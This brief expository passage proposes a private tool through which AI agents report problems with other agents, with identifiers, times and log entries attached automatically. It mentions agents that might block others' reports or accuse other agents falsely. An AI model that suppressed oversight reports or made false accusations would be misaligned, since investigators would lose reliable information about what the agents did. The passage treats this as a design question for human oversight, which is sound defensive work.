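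An organisation could give each agent a reporting tool that the other agents can't see or block. The software should automatically attach the agent's identifier, the time and the relevant log entries, so the agent only has to describe the problem. Investigators would still have to check each report against the logs, because an agent can misunderstand what it sees or accuse another agent falsely. They also couldn't treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing had happened.
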